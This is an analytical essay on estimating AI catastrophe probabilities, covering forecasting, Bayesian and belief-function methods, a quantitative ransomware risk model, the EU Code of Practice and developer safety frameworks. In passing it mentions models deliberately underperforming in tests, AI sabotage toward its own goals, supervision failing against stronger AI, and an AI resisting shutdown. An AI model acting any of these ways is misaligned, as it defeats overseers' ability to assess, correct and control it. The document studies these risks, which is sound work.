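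That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 ranging from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters put the probability near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record is little reason to trust someone's feelings about the probability of rare events. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million questions to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better under a logarithmic score, and a trillion under squared error.

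Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a probability below 1%. Excessive caution about rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But nobody has 1,000 independent questions about AI disasters, so their conclusion still holds for extinction.

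They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They set aside reasons the numbers might be too low because they think those who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. That view about the burden of proof is not evidence that the risk is low.

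### Deciding without a number

One reply to the case against P(doom) is that describing the risk in words is worse than giving a number. Readers differ widely over what "unlikely" or "negligible" means, and vague statements are harder to check for consistency. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction by AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The sceptic would probably never have noticed this without writing the numbers down.

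Another reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when people refuse to state them. If a precaution would certainly prevent a loss and costs 1% as much, someone who weighs expected costs and turns it down is acting as though the loss has a probability below 1%. This is right, but it gives only an upper limit, and a government might turn down a precaution for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work.

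Decisions also depend on how much a precaution would change the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) is openly unsure of the answer. But if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation doesn't require a value for P(doom), but it does require an estimate of how much mathematicians would lower the risk.

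P(doom) can mislead people about whether a hazard requires action. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined an asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The probability of extinction is then about zero, but only because people would act. It is easy to calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary development.

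Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that the same uncertainty applies to this claim, and the objection seems correct. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a particular policy would raise it.

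Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out their own view of the future in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a separate species. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they didn't respond directly to Hubinger's 10% in another essay they published in September 2026. They argued that giving AI systems the right goals can't ensure safety by itself, and that society also needs to monitor and confine them, use AI to defend against AI attacks, and prepare critical services to recover.

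### Which past cases to count

Inductive estimates depend on the choice of reference class, which is an old problem. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. The narrowest class, people exactly like this one, has only one member. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is meant to guide belief, not only those that define it as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies should inform it.

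Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, worked through several reference classes for superhuman AI. These are some of the results for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
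| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everyone | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other feared causes, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest and lowest averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

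Analysts must also make choices within each reference class. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives the next invention a 0.5/(n + 1) probability of causing it after n inventions without an extinction. An analyst who counts ten threatening inventions gets 4.5%, and one who counts 100 gets 0.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the definition of "threatening". Also, if an invention had caused human extinction, nobody would have been left to record it.

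Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In this set, the highest figures come from the effect of humans on other animals, the same comparison that the worried participants used in 2023. Anyone who puts the probability of extinction at 50% needs arguments beyond these classes. The range therefore helps locate a disagreement, but it is far too wide to serve as an estimate.

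### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn proposes reporting how much an expert doesn't know. The method comes from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, "belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

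If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, belief in the suspect's guilt is 80%. Belief in the suspect's innocence is zero, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is no evidence of innocence. The plausibility of guilt is therefore 100%.

For the die with three hidden faces, belief in a star is 1/6, because one face is known to be a star, and its plausibility is 4/6, because two are known to be blank. Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet, with certainty for the claim first, then certainty against it, then ignorance:

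(1/6, 2/6, 3/6)

The three numbers add up to one. Dividing the first by the sum of the first two gives 1/3, which is the natural estimate of the probability from the visible faces.

An expert who says "20%" might mean (0.2, 0.8, 0), with no weight on ignorance, or (0.2, 0, 0.8), with no weight on evidence against a catastrophe. If the expert means the first, but an analyst thinks the expert is only 30% reliable, the triplet becomes (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

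The answers could change how a disagreement looks. Lohn shows that people at 0.1% and 25% might have the same belief in catastrophe:

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability, by Lohn's formula | Probability, splitting ignorance equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 50% |

On these invented numbers, the two groups agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. However, the probabilities in the last column depend on the formula used to convert the triplets. Another common formula, which divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, raises the sceptics' estimate 250-fold, so choosing a formula is much like choosing a prior.

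### Dempster's rule

To combine independent experts, Dempster's rule multiplies their certainties and removes the contradictions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of none, and another is 20% and 80% certain. In Lohn's worked example:

- They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- They agree on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict with weight 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

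Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. A variant called Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. The results depend heavily on how the analyst reads the experts' original numbers:

| Meaning of the experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Dempster: belief and plausibility | Yager: belief and plausibility |
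|---|---|---|
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |
| Ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |

Multiplying the two experts' odds also gives 4.2% if they started from a shared prior of 1 to 1, which is a strange starting point for human extinction. If both had started at 1%, each would have found strong evidence of danger, and combining their evidence correctly would give 81%. So when the triplets contain no ignorance, Dempster's rule implicitly uses a prior of even odds.

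With full ignorance, adding experts can only raise the belief in catastrophe. Ten experts who are each 15% certain and have no counter-evidence would produce a belief of 80%, even if they had all relied on the same book. Lohn warns that the rule is only for independent experts and suggests a version of the geometric pool for experts who share evidence.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a more troubling case. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict and divides by the 0.0001 that remains, which makes the tumour 100% certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

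Defenders of the rule answer that this result is correct if both doctors are completely reliable. Each has ruled out the other's favourite diagnosis, so only the tumour remains, and Bayes' rule would give the same result from an even prior. If the conclusion seems absurd, that is because we don't believe both doctors are infallible. Treating each as 99% reliable gives 49% for meningitis, 49% for concussion and 1.5% for the tumour.

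This defends the mathematics well, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the rule. Lowering the doctors' reliability from 100% to 99% changes the answer from certainty to 1.5%, and nobody knows the reliability of AI experts that precisely. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that certainty and plausibility may be no easier to judge than probability. The two extra questions are worth asking even if nobody uses a formula to combine the answers.

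### Calculating under every prior

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley represented ignorance differently. They held that a rational person can have a set of ordinary probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single one. Walley allowed a bet to have separate buying and selling prices, whereas de Finetti required one price for both. For a bet that pays $1 if AI causes extinction by 2070, someone who adopts Freitas-Groff's range would buy at 0.01 cents or less, sell at 16.7 cents or more, and do neither in between.

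Robust Bayesian analysis applies this idea to evidence. The analyst chooses a set of reasonable priors, updates each one by Bayes' rule, and reports the range of results. For the system with 10,000 clean trials, the three assessors' priors give a range from 0.01% to 99%, so the record does not settle the question. After a billion clean trials, all three give 0.1% or less, and the choice of prior hardly matters. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method for driverless cars, is similar but reports only the unfavourable end of the range.

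The set of priors has to exclude some, because a set containing every prior between 0% and 100% will still cover that whole range after any amount of inconclusive evidence. People who disagree about which prior is right may therefore also disagree about which priors are reasonable, although agreeing on a range is usually easier.

Suppose a government values preventing extinction at $1,000 trillion, or roughly $120,000 for each person alive. It is considering three precautions, and each would reduce the probability of extinction by a tenth. The expected benefit of each precaution ranges from $10 billion with a prior of 1 in 10,000 to $16.7 trillion with a prior of 1 in 6.

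| Cost of the precaution | Worth it if the probability of extinction is above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001% | Adopt under every prior |
| $500 billion | 0.5% | Depends on the prior |
| $20 trillion | 20% | Reject under every prior |

The range is enough to settle the first and last decisions, even though its highest value is more than 1,600 times its lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit many estimates works well for the first decision. The hard political disputes are probably more like the second decision.

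The value placed on the loss matters as much as the probability. If the government also counted future generations and multiplied the value by 1,000, it would adopt the $500 billion precaution under every prior, and the $20 trillion one at any probability above 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies the bet however small the chance of winning. Using a range of probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because a large enough loss justifies the precaution even at the lowest probability in the range.

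### Dilation and undecided choices

Evidence can make a range wider. In the earlier test for a dangerous system, a failure widened the gap between assessors who started at 0.1% and 20%, but a pass would have narrowed it. In a more puzzling effect called dilation, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and the probability that a certain AI system would resist shutdown is anywhere from 10% to 90%. A person who knows how the coin landed and whether the system would resist reports "match" if the coin landed heads and the system would resist, or if it landed tails and the system wouldn't. Otherwise the person reports "no match". Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. A report of "match" means the coin landed heads if and only if the system would resist, so the probability of heads is now anywhere from 10% to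 90%. A report of "no match" means it landed heads if and only if the system wouldn't resist, which gives the same range.

This can make information look harmful. A bet that costs $40 and pays $100 on heads has an expected gain of $10 before the report. Afterwards, the expected result ranges from a loss of $30 to a gain of $50. Someone who judges bets by the worst case would accept the bet before the report and refuse it afterwards, whatever the report said, and so might pay not to hear it.

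Defenders reply that the wider range is appropriate because the coin's result is now tied to something the person knows little about. The person can also avoid the bad decision by planning in advance to take the bet whatever the report says, since this plan has an expected gain of $10 under every prior in the set. This answers the practical worry if people can stick to their plans.

Adam Elga objects that ranges permit plainly foolish choices. Suppose a person with the same range is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the system would resist shutdown and wins $15 if it wouldn't, and the second reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees $5. But each bet has an expected loss under some of the priors, so a theory that allows any choice favoured by at least one prior lets the person refuse both. Again, the usual reply is to evaluate the choices together as a plan.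 That works if the person knows the second bet is coming, but governments seldom know which decisions they will face next.

People forced to choose between options they can't compare may also choose differently on different occasions, and will then appear irrational (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). A government would appear irrational in this way if it adopted the $500 billion precaution one year and dropped it the next without any new evidence.

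Extra rules can break the tie. Levi suggested considering only the options that some prior favours and choosing the one with the best worst case. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, the most that one could lose by choosing wrongly. Both rules favour the $500 billion precaution, since adopting it wastes at most $490 billion in expectation and rejecting it could mean forgoing $16.2 trillion. At a cost of $15 trillion, the rules give different answers. The worst-case rule still favours the precaution, because it depends only on the 1 in 6 prior. The regret rule favours rejecting it, because adopting it could waste almost $15 trillion and rejecting it could mean forgoing only $1.7 trillion.

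The worst-case rule therefore gives the same answer here as a single estimate of 1 in 6. Someone who finds 1 in 6 too pessimistic as a P(doom) should be equally wary of a rule that bases the decision on that number.

It may be better to start from the decision and ask only whether the probability is above the break-even point. If the precaution costs $500 billion, the break-even point is 0.5%, and the Persuasion Tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 (0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts) lead to opposite decisions. If it cost $300 billion, the break-even point would be 0.3%, and both groups should support it without settling which of them is right.

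## What developers and evaluators report: risk models and the EU Code of Practice

A break-even point is only useful if there is a published probability to compare with it, and AI developers rarely publish one. Their safety frameworks mostly rely on if-then rules, under which the company adds certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, object that these rules measure capabilities instead of risk, and propose estimating the expected harm per year.

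### From hacking tests to dollars a year

Their method starts with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Cybercrime allows hundreds of combinations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, narrowed these down to nine. In one of them, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The expected harm per year is

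gangs × attempts per gang × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They settled on 10 gangs, 200 attempts a year by each, and $0.8 million of damage per success, most of it the cost of recovery. To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into steps:

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
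|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run the gang's own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so their product, 6.4%, is the probability that the whole attack works. The expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year. The method can also be used to calculate the probability of at least one incident, but with 128 expected successes a year, that probability is practically 100%.

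The inputs are uncertain. To get 10 gangs, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from its makers, then multiplied by rough estimates of the share with the right size, target and method. Sources differed on what share of groups both steal and encrypt data. The researchers used 40%, and using 80% would have doubled the total. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers chose 200.

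Multiplying the most likely values also doesn't give the expected harm. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers use a distribution with mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, b the highest and m the most likely. They thought there might be as few as 1 gang or as many as 40. Treating these as the outer limits gives a mean of 13.5 instead of 10. Doing the same for every factor raises the expected harm from $102 million to about $160 million, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

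To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve a certain task but nothing harder, then estimated each factor for attackers with full access to that model. Some of the factors are only weakly related to the test tasks. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations, which they acknowledge is a poor fit.

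A Bayesian network combines the test scores and the experts' estimates. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. The test scores are at the top, and fixing them determines the distributions of the other factors. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a linear pool with equal weights. Each run uses only one expert's answers, unlike *Dissolving AI Risk*, which mixes answers from different people.

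These are the results when a language model supplied the estimates:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly harm | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| One that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row's $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million baseline is a product of most likely values, so the $1 million difference doesn't measure how much AI added. The row is also out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

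### Human experts and a language model

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the effect for all nine scenarios while playing five kinds of security specialist, such as a malware analyst.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm from AI, in some cases more than ten times the model's estimate.

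This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. Errors in quantities also multiply. If one estimator's figures for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage are each 70% lower than another's, its total will be about 37 times lower. The language model also rated it less likely that an AI able to solve every Cybench puzzle would be much use in a real attack, and the human average depended heavily on a few very high values. There is no record of past outcomes that would show which estimates were better.

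Some of the language model's answers were inconsistent. It sometimes estimated less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt said this AI could solve all the easier ones too. In two other scenarios, it estimated that the best AI of 2025 would reduce the harm, partly because it predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value stays the same. For example, if the range for the number of gangs shrinks from 1–40 to 5–15 and the most likely value stays at 10, the mean falls from 13.5 to 10.

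Human experts made mistakes too. One apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same estimate however hard the tasks were.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* questioned whether dividing attacks into steps helps. They guessed that cybersecurity experts would estimate yearly damage better if asked for it directly, especially if they knew more about an AI model than its test scores. That may be right, since experts who judge an outcome as a whole can allow for paths that a list of steps leaves out. But if one expert says only "$50 million" and another says only "$500 million", they can't tell which steps they disagree about. Asking experts for both kinds of estimate would show whether using steps raises or lowers their totals.

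The method also leaves out improved defences and assumes that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. Both choices probably make the estimates too high. However, testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform, and either would make all nine estimates too low. Murray and colleagues expect this shared source of error to outweigh every other uncertainty once the method includes it.

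A second cyber estimate, based on a simpler question, comes from a 2025 pilot survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. Experts and forecasters estimated the probability that at least one attack by a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median roughly tripled when they assumed that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code.

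Both estimates may be hard to check afterwards. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that damage records are too incomplete to reveal modest increases due to AI. A tenfold increase might be visible, but unreported crimes and changing definitions would hide a 20% increase.

### Three ways of asking experts

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them privately, without having to agree. The organisers then combine the revised answers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, and it lets an analyst convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert's best guess is 40% and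 they are 70% confident in a range of 20% to 60%, stretching the range in proportion gives a 90% range of about 14% to 66%.

In the Sheffield method, developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts first make individual judgements, then agree on a single distribution by discussing what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all of them. The method doesn't require a pooling formula, but a persuasive member can have too much influence, and the final distribution may hide a disagreement that IDEA would preserve. It is hard to say what the observer would conclude after hearing a group like the sceptics and worried experts of 2023.

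Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer "seed questions", whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the experts. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th percentile.

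The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while one with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose 90% ranges missed half the answers, scores 0.00014. The method weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. Even without a cutoff, the first expert would get over 4,000 times the weight of the second if their ranges were equally narrow, so one or two people can determine the result.

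Fairly good evidence supports weighting experts this way. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in 2017, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in most of the studies. Robert Clemen had earlier checked fewer studies and found no clear advantage.

For AI hazards, the main difficulty is finding suitable seed questions. An insurer's unpublished claims might provide some for ransomware, but for an AI takeover the organisers would have to use questions about something else, such as next year's test scores, and hope that skill at answering them carries over to judging takeover risk. Even then, the weights might make little difference, because accuracy in the Persuasion Tournament was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk.

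### What the EU Code requires

European law gives developers a reason to produce risk estimates. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for the most advanced models on the EU market. The chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, though that threshold may change (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The Code is voluntary (drafters' statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

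A developer that signs the Code agrees to identify the serious risks from its model, work out how each could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The Code specifically names four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The estimates may be numbers, words or a mixture. A probability distribution would be acceptable, but so would a score such as "moderate".

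The developer then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, the developer does this by comparing its estimates with criteria it has set in advance, including measurable risk tiers. The Code requires developers to define these tiers by what the model can do and allows them to include risk estimates as well. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

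The Code therefore requires much of the reasoning behind a risk estimate, but not a numerical probability, a prior or a pooling rule. Developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, notes that developers must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market. The public may see only a summary of that report.

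### What developers publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* compared eight companies' practices with the EU Code of Practice. It listed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Most thresholds in these frameworks describe capabilities. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. A template that METR based on a draft of the EU Code also describes an unacceptable level of risk as a capability. xAI's framework of August 2025 included a numerical target, that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is the frequency of a behaviour in a test, and converting it to a risk would require knowing how many such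 queries people send and how often an answer leads to harm.

In October 2025, Anthropic came closer to a risk estimate in a pilot report on sabotage. It examined whether its models might act on goals of their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low" but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed. The detailed argument is valuable, but "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. For a loss of $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $10 billion in the first case and $1 million in the second.

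Developers have some of what they need for numerical estimates. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, tells companies to describe the steps of an attack and update the descriptions as attackers change their methods. The ransomware model added numbers to a similar list of steps.

A company might reasonably fear that a numerical estimate would look more precise than it is. After a meeting on the subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended numerical estimates for risks that people can model and systematic descriptions for the rest. That seems sensible, provided the developer explains why it couldn't produce a number when it gives only a description.

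### Numerical thresholds

Other industries do set numerical limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. By the rule of three, test flights alone could confirm this rate only after three billion hours without a catastrophe, so manufacturers rely on analysing the aircraft's parts. For nuclear power, the NRC uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

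Copying the numbers without the units would be a mistake. One catastrophe per billion flight hours is a very strict limit, but one per billion queries would allow a catastrophe every day for a model that receives a billion queries a day. A regulator would also have to divide the acceptable risk among developers. If society accepted a one in a million chance of disaster each year, and ten companies each released ten models a year, each release could add a risk of only about one in 100 million.

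Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and his colleagues proposed a threshold for the gravest risk. In 2025 they defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends in a loss of control of Earth. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had studied the question, maintained that the bomb could not destroy the Earth in this way.

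Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant before they build such systems, and estimates that it is above 90%. He and his colleagues studied four games in which weaker AI systems try to supervise stronger ones. When the stronger system had a large advantage, supervision succeeded in 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the game. This is evidence that supervision may fail, but using it to estimate the probability of losing control of Earth requires assumptions about how large the advantage would be, what else would protect people, and what a system that escaped supervision would do.

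Few people who have estimated the risk of AI would accept that it already meets Compton's limit. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is more than 1,000 times higher. But that estimate covers all AI over many decades, so it can't show whether a particular model should be released.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probability estimates with requirements that certain failures must not happen. Similar requirements for AI would avoid some disputes about priors. But engineers can't yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

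### The convenient prior

A company that must show that its risk is below a threshold may choose assumptions that produce that result. Suppose a regulator will approve the earlier system, which had 10,000 clean trials, only if the chance of at least one failure in its next million trials is at most 1%. A developer who starts with a 0.01% chance that the system cannot fail calculates a 50% chance of failure, so the regulator rejects the system. Starting with 2% instead reduces the calculated chance of failure to about 0.5%, and the regulator approves the system. The test results are the same in both cases, and it would be hard to show that the developer chose 2% dishonestly.

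This is a strong objection to letting developers choose their own priors, but a much weaker one to thresholds in general. Developers can satisfy a vague standard such as "very low" just as easily by making convenient assumptions, and those assumptions are harder to spot. A regulator could require developers to publish their prior before testing begins. It could also set a range of priors itself and require the result to be below the threshold for all of them, as in robust Bayesian analysis. The second rule would sometimes reject safe systems, and the regulator would have to defend its range.

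Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A small experiment by Murray and colleagues gives some support for outside review. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the reasons given for them, and warned a reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. They had raised one of these from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested about 60%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one reviewer who had been warned, but it suggests that experts can catch large distortions even if they can't determine the exact value.

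An outside audit helps only if it covers the probability estimate, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without examining that estimate. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may also be reluctant to challenge the company's assumptions.

### Checking an estimate

A reader can't check a probability of harm without knowing what it refers to and how somebody calculated it. The ransomware estimate supplies most of this:

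| What a reader needs | Ransomware estimate |
|---|---|
| Definition of the event | A gang steals and encrypts the data of a company with 75 to 250 employees |
| Period | One year |
| Exposure | 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts |
| Evidence used | Sources or stated guesses for the baseline numbers |
| Prior | Ranges for each factor without help from AI |
| Pooling rule | Equal weight for each expert |
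| Results under other priors | Only partly: separate results for human experts and the language model |

These details made it possible to work out that the total would double if 80% of groups both stole and encrypted data, and that using mean values would raise it by more than half. GovAI's worm survey also clearly states the event, the year and what respondents had to assume about AI.

Developers' reports usually describe the hazard and the evidence. They less often state the period and exposure, and they give conclusions such as "very low" without a prior or pooling rule. Academic tests have similar gaps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fairness tests for AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. The paper proposes a standard "report card" for AI risks and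 recommends saying whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak. This would help readers distinguish a 1% based on thousands of incidents from a 1% based on one person's guess.

Reports omit results under other priors more often than any other item, although a developer with a numerical risk model can repeat the calculation with another prior in minutes. If the risk is 0.5% under one prior and 50% under another, a regulator would want to know that before the AI model is released.
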